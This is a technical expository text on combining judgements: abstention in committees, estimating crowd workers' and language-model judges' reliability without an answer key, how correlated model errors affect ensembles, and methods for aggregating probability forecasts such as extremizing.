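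Someone who draws a white ball knows they have no information, but the decision to abstain is harder for people who have some. Morton and Tyran (2011), in *Let the experts decide?*, found that the less informed members of a committee mostly abstained when the gap in information was large, as they should. But many also abstained when the gap was small and the group would have done better if everyone had voted. According to *Corruption in Committees*, they did so about half the time. For example, suppose one member has a hit rate of 0.7 and two have a hit rate of 0.65. If all three vote, the majority is right with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.35²) + 0.3 × 0.65² = 74.1%. If the weaker two abstain, the group is right only 70% of the time.

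Mooers and colleagues compared people who know their hit rates with people who must estimate their own. In their first experiment, 300 participants looked for a prize in one of two boxes. The computer gave each of them a tip and the probability that it was right, which was 70% for the one in five who were experts and between 50% and 70% for the rest. In theory, non-experts should abstain if their tip has less than about a 58% chance of being right. This applied to 40% of them, and the actual abstention rate was close to that.

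Participants were about 80 percentage points less likely to abstain with the most reliable tip than with the least reliable. The differences in group accuracy between universal voting and voting with abstention were too small to be statistically significant, as the theory predicts, so the researchers simulated 100,000 repetitions from the participants' choices and looked at the decisions on which the two rules disagreed. Universal voting did better in 44% of repetitions for groups of five and 31% for groups of fifteen.

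Participants were much worse at deferring when they could hand their vote to an expert instead of abstaining. They handed it over between two and three and a half times as often as they should have. The researchers suspect that participants compare their own tip with the expert's and forget that the group also loses a separate opinion.

In the second experiment, 550 people recruited online watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether a small fraction was drifting left or right. Nobody told them how likely they were to be right, but they had completed six practice blocks of 20 judgements and then seen their score on each block. This gave them far more practice than Karge's agents, though no feedback on individual answers. The average hit rate was 59% on the easier version and 56% on the harder one. Over 120 judgements, 9% of participants on the easier version and 12% on the harder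 one scored below 50%.

This time, skill barely predicted who voted. On the easier version, a participant who scored 70% on a block was only about two percentage points less likely to abstain than one who scored 50%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores on 20 judgements depend a lot on luck, so any real relationship would look weaker than it is. Abstention that is unrelated to skill only makes the electorate smaller. Universal voting had the highest accuracy at every group size, and abstention was slightly less accurate. In the simulated repetitions, universal voting beat abstention 58% of the time for groups of five and 69% for groups of fifteen, and the two were about even for the group of 125.

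The participants were not overconfident on average. Afterwards, they estimated their own hit rates at 58% on the easier version and 55% on the harder one, each within a percentage point of the actual rate. But they overrated the experts, who were the top fifth of recent scorers. They estimated the experts' hit rates at 71% and 70%, when the actual rates were 63% and 59%.

That mistake can make even people who judge their own skill correctly abstain too often. By McMurray's rule, if the other voters have an average hit rate of 0.71, the threshold is 0.61, and a person at 0.58 should abstain. If their average is really 0.63, the threshold falls to 0.57 and the same person should vote. People's beliefs about their skill relative to the experts strongly predicted whether they voted, but their actual skill did not. The two questions about beliefs came at the end and paid only 25 cents, so the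 individual answers are rough.

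## Judges with no answer key: crowd workers and language models

Weighting a committee's members by their track records requires correct answers to past questions, and these are often unavailable. A company that pays crowd workers a few cents to say which photographs are suitable for children has no correct answers to check them against, and neither does a researcher who asks several language models which of two essays is better. But the judges' accuracy still affects how often they agree. Two people who are usually right usually agree with each other, while someone who answers by flipping a coin agrees with everyone about half the time.

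### What three judges reveal about one another

Suppose two judges err independently, with hit rates p₁ and p₂ and edges e₁ and e₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Substituting p = (1 + e)/2 gives

P(agree) = (1 + e₁e₂)/2.

Twice the agreement rate minus 1 therefore equals the product of the two edges. Call this number the *excess agreement*, c₁₂. One pair of judges gives one equation with two unknowns, but three judges give three equations with three unknowns:

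c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = (e₁e₂)(e₁e₃)/(e₂e₃) = e₁².

Suppose three judges have hit rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so their edges are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 62% of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 56%, and judges 2 and 3 on 54%. Someone who sees only these agreement rates can double each one and subtract 1 to get excess agreements of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Judge 1's edge, e₁, then satisfies e₁² = 0.24 × 0.12/0.08 = 0.36, so e₁ = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.4 and 0.2 for the other two.

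The square root could also be −0.6, because the products would be the same if all three edges were negative. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, David Karger, Sewoong Oh and Devavrat Shah point out that reversing every correct answer and the sign of every worker's edge leaves the statistics of the workers' answers unchanged. More data therefore cannot determine the sign, so they assume that workers do better than chance on average. They suggest this assumption can also be justified by defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say.

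The ambiguity arises only with yes-or-no questions. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, prove that with three or more options, the agreement among three judges at a time also determines the sign, provided that at least three judges differ from random guessers and wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. For K options, their formula contains the factor K − 2, which is zero when there are only two.

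Agreement is also a weak signal. If judge 1 answers N questions with a key, the estimate of the judge's edge has a standard deviation of 0.8/√N. With only the three agreement rates, the standard deviation is about 4.1/√N, mostly because the excess agreement between the two weaker judges is so small. For 1,000 questions, the estimate is 0.6 ± 0.025 with a key and 0.6 ± 0.13 without one. Matching the precision of an answer key would take about 26 times as many questions. Adding judges helps, because each new judge can be paired with every existing one.

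### Dawid and Skene's method

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene considered several clinicians who classify the same patients when nobody knows the patients' true condition. They used *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which alternates between guessing the answers and guessing the judges' reliability. With one hit rate per judge, the method works like this:

1. Give each judge a starting hit rate, such as the share of questions on which the judge sided with the majority.
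2. For each question, add the log-odds weights of the judges who said yes and subtract those of the judges who said no. If the total is S, the answer is yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−S)).
3. For each judge, average the probabilities that the judge's answers were right. The result is the judge's new hit rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the hit rates stop changing.

Suppose the three judges answer 1,000 questions, and the answers fall exactly as the probabilities predict.

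| Votes | Questions | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Chance that the majority is right, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 360 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Judge 1 outvoted | 180 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Judge 2 outvoted | 200 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Judge 3 outvoted | 260 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The starting hit rates are the shares of questions on which each judge agrees with the majority: 82%, 80% and 74%. They are all too high, because each judge's own vote counts toward the majority. Step 2 turns them into the probabilities in the third column. Step 3 then gives judge 1 a hit rate of 0.36 × 0.981 + 0.18 × 0.286 + 0.20 × 0.764 + 0.26 × 0.865 = 0.78, and the others 0.75 and 0.67. After another round the estimates are 0.77, 0.74 and 0.64, and further rounds bring them slowly to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. By then the method follows judge 1 even when the other two both disagree with judge 1, and it gets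 800 questions right, compared with 788 for majority vote.

Dawid and Skene's full model lets each judge's hit rate depend on the true answer. Bienaymé thought court records were too limited for this, but if three judges' individual votes are recorded, the frequencies of the eight possible voting patterns give seven equations. There are also seven unknowns, namely two hit rates for each judge and the share of questions whose answer is yes.

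EM is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Karger, Oh and Shah describe it as very sensitive to its starting point, which makes the quality of the result hard to predict. It can also get stuck when a judge's estimated hit rate reaches 1. That judge then has infinite weight, so their answers become the inferred truth, and the next round again estimates their hit rate as 1.

### What a Beta prior adds

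Raykar and colleagues brought Beta priors to the problem in 2010. Two years later Liu, Peng and Ihler, in *Variational Inference for Crowdsourcing*, assumed that each worker's hit rate is a draw from Beta(α, β) and derived a method close to EM. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) restates the resulting update. If r is the sum of the probabilities that a judge's m answers were right, the new hit rate is

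(α + r)/(α + β + m).

This is the pseudo-count update used for a track record, with the expected number of correct answers in place of the actual number. With a Beta(2,1) prior, a judge whose five answers all match the inferred truth gets a hit rate of 7/8 and a weight of log 7 ≈ 1.95, whereas plain EM would give an infinite weight.

The prior also settles the sign, meaning whether the judges are better or worse than chance. Hit rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 fit the three judges' answers exactly as well as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 do. But the density of Beta(2,1) is proportional to p, so the prior density of the higher set is (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 14 times that of the lower set. For Beta(6,4) the factor is 14² = 196, because the exponent on 14 is α − β. A symmetrical prior such as Beta(1,1) gives a factor of 1, so it doesn't determine the sign.

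Without an answer key, the distribution of a judge's reliability does not stay Beta after an update. Suppose a question has an 80% chance of being a yes, and a judge from the Beta(6,4) pool says yes. The judge is right with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08) = 6/7, so the updated distribution is a mixture of Beta(7,4), with weight 6/7, and Beta(6,5), with weight 1/7. After a hundred answers the mixture would have 101 parts. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) avoids this growth by replacing the mixture after each answer with a single Beta distribution that matches its moments. The expected-count update, which adds 6/7 to the first parameter and 1/7 to the second, gives the same mean as the mixture, 0.623, but a standard deviation of 0.140 instead of 0.143, so it slightly overstates how much the answer revealed about the judge.

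Liu and colleagues report that accuracy depends critically on the prior, and that with a good one these simple methods do about as well as far more complicated models. *Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (2016) reports that they recommended Beta(2,1). It also estimates the prior from the unlabelled answers by guessing the labels, measuring the spread of workers' hit rates against those guesses, and repeating. As the committee section mentioned, Manino and colleagues found that the exact values of α and β matter little. The two findings may be compatible if a prior mainly has to be skewed in the right direction.

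Evaluators of AI systems now also put priors on the reliability of their judges. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion understanding, uses a Beta(10,2) prior for each human annotator to keep estimates away from 0 and 1 when data are scarce. *STABLEVAL* (2026) uses Dirichlet priors, which extend the Beta to more than two options, for the same reason. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to the yes-or-no verdicts of language models and adds 0.5 to every count, which amounts to a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. Because that prior is symmetrical, it doesn't favour judges being right over being wrong, so the paper settles this separately by agreement with the majority vote.

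### Spammers and hammers

Karger, Oh and Shah mention the Beta distribution as one possible model of a crowd, but their main example is the *spammer-hammer* model, in which a share q of the workers, the hammers, are always right, and the rest, the spammers, flip coins. A single mistake means very different things in the two models. The opening section compared a crowd drawn from Beta(6,4) with one containing 12.7% hammers. In the Beta crowd, a worker with ten correct answers out of ten has an expected hit rate of 0.80, and one with nine has 0.75. In the spammer-hammer crowd, a worker with ten is a hammer with probability 0.127/(0.127 + 0.873/1024) = 99.3%, while a single mistake proves that a worker is a spammer whose answers are worthless.

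Their own algorithm needs no prior, so it avoids the choice between the two. It alternates between scoring questions and scoring workers. A question's score is the sum of its answers (+1 or −1), each weighted by the reliability score of the worker who gave it. A worker's reliability score is the sum of that worker's answers, each weighted by the score of the question. When the algorithm computes a question's score for use in rating a particular worker, it leaves out that worker's answer, so that workers are not rated on agreement with their own answers.

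The algorithm beats majority vote only if there is enough overlap. If each question gets ℓ answers and each worker answers r questions, the condition is (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1, where q is the average squared edge. For Beta(6,4), q is 0.127, so (ℓ − 1)(r − 1) must exceed 62. With five answers per question, each worker then has to answer at least 17 questions. Below the threshold, further rounds made the results worse in the paper's experiments, and EM behaved similarly. A requester is then better off with a majority vote.

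Liu and colleagues later showed that majority vote and the algorithm of Karger, Oh and Shah are special cases of a more general procedure. In 2017, Bonald and Combes again used triples of workers in their triangular estimation method. Manino and colleagues note that such non-Bayesian methods are easier to analyse but put strong constraints on which workers answer which questions.

### Language models that rate one another

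One advantage of language models over crowd workers for these methods is that every model can answer every question cheaply, so the overlap between judges is complete. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, estimate hit rates from a table of how often each model gives each answer when another model gives a particular one. One version searches for the hit rates whose predicted table is closest to the observed one. For yes-or-no questions, this extends the three-judge calculation; with four models, there are six agreement rates for estimating four unknown edges. The other version scores the models against the output of a simpler rule, used in place of an answer key.

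The simpler rule, *inverse surprising popularity*, compares each answer's votes with the votes expected if every model had given a different answer. For yes-or-no questions, this is a weighted vote in which a model's weight is its average rate of agreement with the others. In one simulation, four models with hit rates of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 get weights of 0.56, 0.61, 0.64 and 0.66. Any three models can still outvote the fourth, so the weights matter only in two-against-two ties. They raise accuracy to 90.2%, from 85.0% for a majority vote with random tie-breaking. Log-odds weights reach 91.2% because they favor the best and worst models when those two disagree with the middle two.

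The gains were smaller on real questions. The table shows the results for four of the stronger models, including GPT-4o, on human preferences between two answers, a general-knowledge test, and predictions of which mothers would drop out of a health programme in India.

| Questions | Majority vote | Weights from agreement | Best single model, known afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (preferences) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
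| MMLU (knowledge) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The first version beat majority vote in 47 of 48 cases, which covered 16 combinations of models on each of the three sets of questions. But when Ai and colleagues added four weaker models to the four strong ones, the weighted vote's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 72.4% on UltraFeedback and from 90.4% to about 88.5% on MMLU. Extra voters cannot reduce accuracy if errors are independent and the weights are correct, so at least one of those conditions failed.

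### A jury of nine small models

In October 2026, Rozza and colleagues published the most detailed test of label-free weights. Their nine models each had at most 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and their accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%. The 1,560 questions came from MMLU, two other multiple-choice sets on science and everyday situations, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers used EM to estimate the models' hit rates from their answers to half of the questions, without the answer key, and measured accuracy on the other half. They repeated this for ten random splits.

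With several possible answers, the log-odds weight becomes log(mp/(1 − p)), where p is the model's hit rate and m is the number of wrong options. This formula assumes that the model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. On a four-option question, the weight is zero at a hit rate of 1/4. EM estimated the weakest model's hit rate at 0.23, so its answers counted slightly against the options it chose.

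The researchers also asked each model every question eight times, with some randomness in the output. A model that answers A five times and B three times gives five-eighths of its weight to A and three-eighths to B. The experiment tested split votes and better weights in every combination.

| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Weights from an answer key | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
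| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Most common of eight answers | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| All eight answers | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

Rozza and colleagues attribute 8.4 points to the answer distributions and a further 5.5 to the weights. The split depends on which change is made first. If the weights come first, they add 9.3 points and the distributions add 4.6, because both changes correct the answers to some of the same questions. The middle row shows that the extra samples help little if each model still casts a single vote with equal weight.

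The weights from agreement scored 0.6 points higher than weights of the same form fitted with the answer key. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.1 to 1.2 points with the ten fits held fixed, and −0.6 to 2.0 when the researchers included random variation in fitting. They found no benefit from the key but could not rule out a small one. The weights fitted with the key were based on accuracy on single answers, and weights fitted to the sampled answers narrowed the gap to 0.3 points.

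The jury beat the best model in the pool by 2.0 points, and most of that gain came from the 120 mathematics problems. The best model was mediocre at those, scoring 59.8% to the jury's 79.8%. On the two largest sets, where that model was also the strongest, the jury only matched it. Majority vote did far worse than the best model because the pool contained so many weak voters.

EM was unstable here too. With one answer per model, every split had a second solution that fitted the data better but was right only about 9% of the time. In that solution, the strongest models were estimated to be very unreliable, so their votes counted against the answers they chose. EM avoided this solution when every hit rate started at 0.6 and reached it every time when they started at 0.3. A weak Beta prior would probably not have helped. The false solution's log-likelihood was higher by between 33 and 114, but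 under Beta(2,1), moving one model from the highest hit rate the researchers allowed, 0.98, to the lowest, 0.02, lowers the log prior density by only log 49 = 3.9, or at most 35 for nine models. The researchers suggest detecting failed fits without an answer key by checking how often they agree with the most popular answer. In pools of three models, failed fits agreed with it on 17% of questions and the other fits on 67%.

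*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) samples one model repeatedly, keeps a Dirichlet distribution over its possible answers to a question, and stops when the model's most frequent answer is clear. In the yes-or-no case, three identical answers turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(4,1), which puts 15/16 of its mass on the side of that answer. The distribution describes which answers the model tends to give, and its most frequent answer may be wrong. Adding a weaker model can help correct such errors. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, a pool of models scoring 90% and 73% reached 93.3%, one problem more than the better model alone, with weights fitted to the answer key.

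### When agreement comes from shared mistakes

Everything so far assumes that judges err independently. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are copies of the same program, with a hit rate of 0.6, and judge 3 is independent of them, with a hit rate of 0.8. The copies always agree, so c₁₂ = 1, while c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The three-judge formula gives e₁² = 1 × 0.12/0.12 = 1 and e₃² = 0.12 × 0.12/1 = 0.0144. The estimated hit rates are therefore 1 for each copy and 0.56 for judge 3. A vote weighted by these estimates is right 60% of the time, while judge 3 alone is right 80% of the time.

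Milder overlap between judges' errors inflates every judge's estimated hit rate. If all judges have the same edge e and the correctness of any two has correlation ρ, their excess agreement is e² + ρ(1 − e²). Three judges with a hit rate of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.33 have an excess agreement of 0.04 + 0.33 × 0.96 = 0.36. The formula then gives each an estimated edge of 0.6, or a hit rate of 0.8. When Rozza and colleagues ran the two methods of Ai and colleagues on their own models, the estimates ranked the models almost perfectly but overstated their hit rates by 0.14 and 0.10 on average. Shared errors are one likely reason for the overstatement.

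A correlation of 0.33 between judges' errors is realistic for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions from each of four sets. In three sets, the models judged what follows from a short text, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the correct answer. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses. The average correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the four sets.

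| Questions | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Best single model, known afterwards | Predicted majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the nine models were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The survey-statistics formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) from the section on juries gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 effective votes. Correlation alone does not determine how accurate a weighted vote can be, so Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme can overcome it. On SNLI, a weighted vote that followed the best model would have gained 6.5 points. The experiment's supervised weights were proportional to accuracy,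 so they were almost equal on MNLI, where accuracies were between 0.64 and 0.72. Kohli's conclusion has better support from the result for Dawid and Skene's method, which had no answer key and could not find the best model either.

Some overlap between judges can be detected without an answer key. Four independent judges must satisfy c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃, because all three products equal e₁e₂e₃e₄. A pair of near-copies breaks this equality, but a misconception that affects every judge equally preserves it and looks like skill, because it raises all six agreement rates together.

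Choosing models from different companies does not reliably reduce the correlation between their votes. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. Rozza and colleagues found that models from different lineages shared wrong answers as often as models from the same one. Asking the models in Kohli's panel to reason step by step also raised the correlation.

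Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, did find closer ties within families. They turned medical exam questions into yes-or-no form and gave them to twelve models. Their correlations measure a hidden normal variable behind each model's errors, and these were 0.7 to 0.8 among OpenAI's models and 0.4 to 0.5 across companies. In their model one part of the hidden variable is common to all the models and acts as the question's difficulty. It is therefore a case of one draw per question, with another curve in the place of the Beta. For models with accuracy a and hidden correlation ρ, the error of an unlimited ensemble is

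Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.55, the average they measured, this is Φ(−0.84/0.74) = 12.8%. A hidden correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 0.33 between the votes themselves, so it is in line with Kohli's figures.

The researchers then asked which models to consult when the budget allows only a few. If errors were independent, the most accurate models would be the best choice. Because errors are correlated, the researchers added models one at a time, each time choosing the one whose answers added the most information about the truth to those already collected. Five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3% on the medical questions, compared with 17.0% when chosen by accuracy. The method tended to select strong models from different companies, whereas a rule that simply penalised overlap included weak ones. The method needs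 an answer key, which the researchers had for 80% of the questions, and with more than about six models there was too little data to estimate how their answers combine.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the dependence between judges when combining their votes. They show that a rule that assumes independence can choose the wrong side even when it has every judge's hit rate right. For example, two judges that are copies of each other, each with a hit rate of 0.6, may vote against an independent judge with a hit rate of 0.65. Log-odds weights give the copies 0.81 together and the independent judge 0.62, but the copies amount to one voter with a weight of 0.41, so the independent judge should win. The paper's Ising models, which come from the physics of interacting magnets, add terms for pairs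 of judges, and they did better than the classical methods on three real datasets.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Rozza and colleagues added a "lure" to their model, a wrong answer that attracts a whole group of models on a question, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The GLAD model, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes for language-model annotators, gives each question a difficulty. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−ab)), where a is the judge's ability and b is the question's easiness. If b is negative, as on a trick question, the most able judges are the most likely to be wrong. *AGORA* (2026), which deals with ratings on a scale, notes that Dawid and Skene's model sorts items into classes, so it does not fit quality that varies continuously and may then do no better than a plain average.

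The surest protection is a modest set of questions with known answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses such a set to weight language-model judges by the Beta rule for track records, starting from a flat prior. Because that rule treats the judges as independent, Li fits a correction that maps the stated probabilities to the frequencies observed on the known questions. Rozza and colleagues' jury shows why such a correction matters, since it was 99.1% confident on average but right 76.9% of the time.

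With the correction, keeping all the judges gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate on all four of Li's benchmarks. On the benchmark with the largest difference, the typical probability assigned to the right answer was 99.4% with 174 judges and 98.7% with five. Without the correction, dropping the weak judges could improve raw accuracy. Li's advice to keep them therefore applies to people who want a reliable probability and have labelled questions to calibrate it.

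## A forecasting tournament with stated probabilities

In a forecasting tournament, participants state a probability for each event, such as whether a stock index will close above a certain level on a certain day. Once the organisers know the outcome, they usually score each forecast with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

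Skill now means leaning to the right side of 50% and by the right amount. Suppose three people each lean the right way on 80% of questions. Anna always gives her favoured side 80%, so her Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Ben always gives his side 99% and scores 0.196. Carla always gives hers 60% and scores 0.20. Only Anna is *calibrated*, meaning that the events she rates at 80% happen 80% of the time.

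Good forecasts must be *sharp*, or far from the base rate, as well as calibrated. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* that where it rains on 45% of days, a person who always forecasts a 45% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but provides no new information.

### What a yes or no leaves out

If an organiser rounded every forecast to yes or no and took a majority vote, Anna, Ben and Carla would look identical, and the group's decision could change. Suppose two forecasters say 55% and a third says 5%. The majority vote is yes. But if all three are calibrated, have independent information and start from even odds, the combined odds of yes are (55/45)² × (5/95) = 0.079, a probability of 7%.

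This is the same rule as Nitzan and Paroush's, except that the log-odds weights come directly from the calibrated forecasts, so they don't have to be estimated from track records.

Suppose that each forecaster's probabilities are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts rounded to yes or no are then right 75% of the time on average. Each rounded forecast multiplies the error bound for weighted votes by 2√(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.866, while each unrounded probability multiplies it by the average of 2√(p(1 − p)), which is π/4 ≈ 0.785. The bound falls below 1% with 28 forecasters who answer yes or no, or with 17 who state probabilities.

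### One distribution, three jobs

Research on forecasting uses the Beta distribution for several purposes, and the repeated use of α and β makes them easy to confuse.

In all the earlier cases, a Beta distribution described how skill varied across people. It can do the same in a tournament, where the data are each forecaster's results on many resolved questions.

A Beta distribution can also describe the *spread of forecasts on one question*. It is fitted to the probabilities that different people gave for the event, so nobody needs to know the outcome. A narrow curve means that people agree, but their forecasts may still be inaccurate. A hundred forecasts near 60% produce a very narrow Beta around 0.6, whether they come from experts with separate sources or readers of the same newspaper.

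A comment under the forum post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* reports a test of whether fitting such a curve produces a better group forecast, using 856 questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. All five methods tested gave recent forecasts more weight.

| Group forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
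| Median of the fitted Beta | 0.118 | 0.378 |
| Median forecast | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Average forecast | 0.122 | 0.391 |
| Mean of the fitted Beta | 0.123 | 0.396 |

The fitted Beta did about as well as the simpler averages. Its mean stays close to the plain average even when one forecast is extreme. If four people say 10% and one says 0.1%, the plain average is 8.0%, the mean of the fitted Beta is just under 8%, and averaging the log-odds gives 4.2%. The fitted median did a little better than the fitted mean because the median of a lopsided Beta lies further from 50% than its mean, as with Beta(4,1), which has a mean of 0.80 and a median of 0.84. The commenter noted that this advantage had shrunk in recent data, as the Metaculus community became better calibrated.

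The remaining job has nothing to do with variation between people. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, use the Beta as a *recalibration curve*, a function that turns one probability into another. Their *Beta-transformed linear pool* first averages the forecasts p₁, …, pₖ with weights wᵢ that sum to 1, and then applies the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution:

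group forecast = I_x(α, β), where x = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

I_x(α, β) is the share of a Beta(α, β) distribution that lies below x. The organiser chooses α, β and the weights to fit past questions. With α = β = 1 the curve is a straight line and leaves the average unchanged. With α = β = 5, an average of 0.7 becomes

I₀.₇(5, 5) = 0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040 = 0.90.

The five terms are the probabilities of five, six, seven, eight and nine heads in nine tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their sum is Condorcet's formula for the accuracy of a majority of nine voters who are each right 70% of the time. Whenever α = β = m for a whole number m, the curve equals the accuracy of a majority of 2m − 1 independent voters.

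Unequal values of α and β shift the curve to one side, which can correct a group that overrates the chance of yes. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method to forecasts of quantities such as temperature and notes that the curve also works on a single forecaster. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes a later version that uses a mixture of Beta curves and did substantially better than plain averaging in simulations and real examples. Plain averaging is still more common in practice, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025).

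### Why an average needs correcting

Ranjan and Gneiting proved that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated and lacks sharpness. A coin game in *Bias, Information, Noise*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, shows why. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who sees only the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails.

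A second forecaster sees only the second toss. Both forecasters are calibrated. If both tosses land heads, each forecaster says 50%, so the average is 50%, although the event is certain. If only one toss lands heads, the average is 25%, although the event is impossible.

The general reason takes two lines. A calibrated forecast's variance equals its covariance with the outcome. Let two calibrated forecasts have variances V₁ and V₂. Their average has a covariance with the outcome of (V₁ + V₂)/2, but a variance of only

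(V₁ + V₂)/2 − ¼ × (variance of the difference between the forecasts).

Unless the forecasts are identical, their average varies too little given the information it contains. In the coin game, the average has a variance of 0.031 and a covariance with the outcome of 0.0625, so a straight-line fit predicts an outcome twice as far from the base rate as the average is. *Extremizing* corrects for this by moving the average away from the middle.

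### The Good Judgment tournament

The best-known data come from a series of tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which recruited forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and blogs. Their 2014 study covers 2,365 forecasters and 166 yes-or-no questions about international affairs, such as whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify a bailout fund by a given date. The forecasters had at least a bachelor's degree and earned $150 for taking part, regardless of their accuracy. Leaderboards showed the twenty best Brier scores.

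The median question attracted about 690 forecasters, but most of them never updated their forecast. Forecasters also rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5, choosing 1 or 2 in 56% of cases and 5 in only 2%.

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues used these self-ratings to decide how far to move a forecast away from 50%. In their model, the best available log-odds of an event, X, drifts from day to day. A forecaster in expertise group j states log-odds of bⱼX plus random error. If bⱼ is below 1, the group's forecasts lie too close to 50%. For example, if bⱼ is 0.5, a typical forecast of 70% has log-odds of 0.85, which the model doubles to 1.69, or 84%.

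The forecasts alone cannot determine how much they need to be stretched, because doubling every bⱼ and halving X predicts the same data. The researchers therefore fixed one group's bⱼ at 1, fitted everything else, and then chose the single scaling constant that gave the best scores on questions with known outcomes.

All five groups' forecasts needed stretching away from 50%, and the groups with more self-rated expertise needed less. The two lowest groups were hard to tell apart, so people who know little about a topic may be poor at judging how little they know. The researchers' explanation is that someone with partial information sensibly stays near 50% and moves away only as information accumulates. They stress that this result applies to groups, and individual members may still be overconfident, as many earlier studies have found.

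To compare methods, they fitted each one on nine-tenths of the questions and scored its daily forecasts on the remaining tenth, rotating until they had tested the methods on every question.

| Method | Brier score, averaged over days | Brier score, averaged over questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by expertise group and recency | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| The same average, passed through a Beta curve | 0.104 | 0.091 |
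| Average of log-odds, stretched by expertise group | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| Drifting model, no stretching | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Drifting model, stretched by expertise group | 0.096 | 0.082 |

Both ways of pushing an average outwards helped almost equally, so the choice of curve seems to matter less than the decision to use one. The researchers suspect that these two methods sometimes pushed too far, because their scores varied a lot. The differences in the table are also small compared with the variation from one question to the next. The researchers had reversed the wording of some questions so that exactly half resolved yes, which made 50% the natural point to push away from. This is not true of most sets of questions.

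### When to push and when to pull back

The less the forecasters' information overlaps, the further their average should be moved from the base rate. Suppose that ten calibrated forecasters all say 60% about an event with an even base rate. If they all relied on the same report, the group knows no more than one of them, and the combined forecast should stay at 60%. If each has independent evidence, the combined odds are 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

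Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, model the cases in between. Each of N forecasters knows a share δ of everything that will decide the event, and any two of them have a share λ of their knowledge in common. The right group forecast comes from averaging the forecasts on the scale of a normal distribution, which is similar to averaging log-odds, and multiplying the result by

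m√(1 − δ)/√(1 − mδ), where m = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ).

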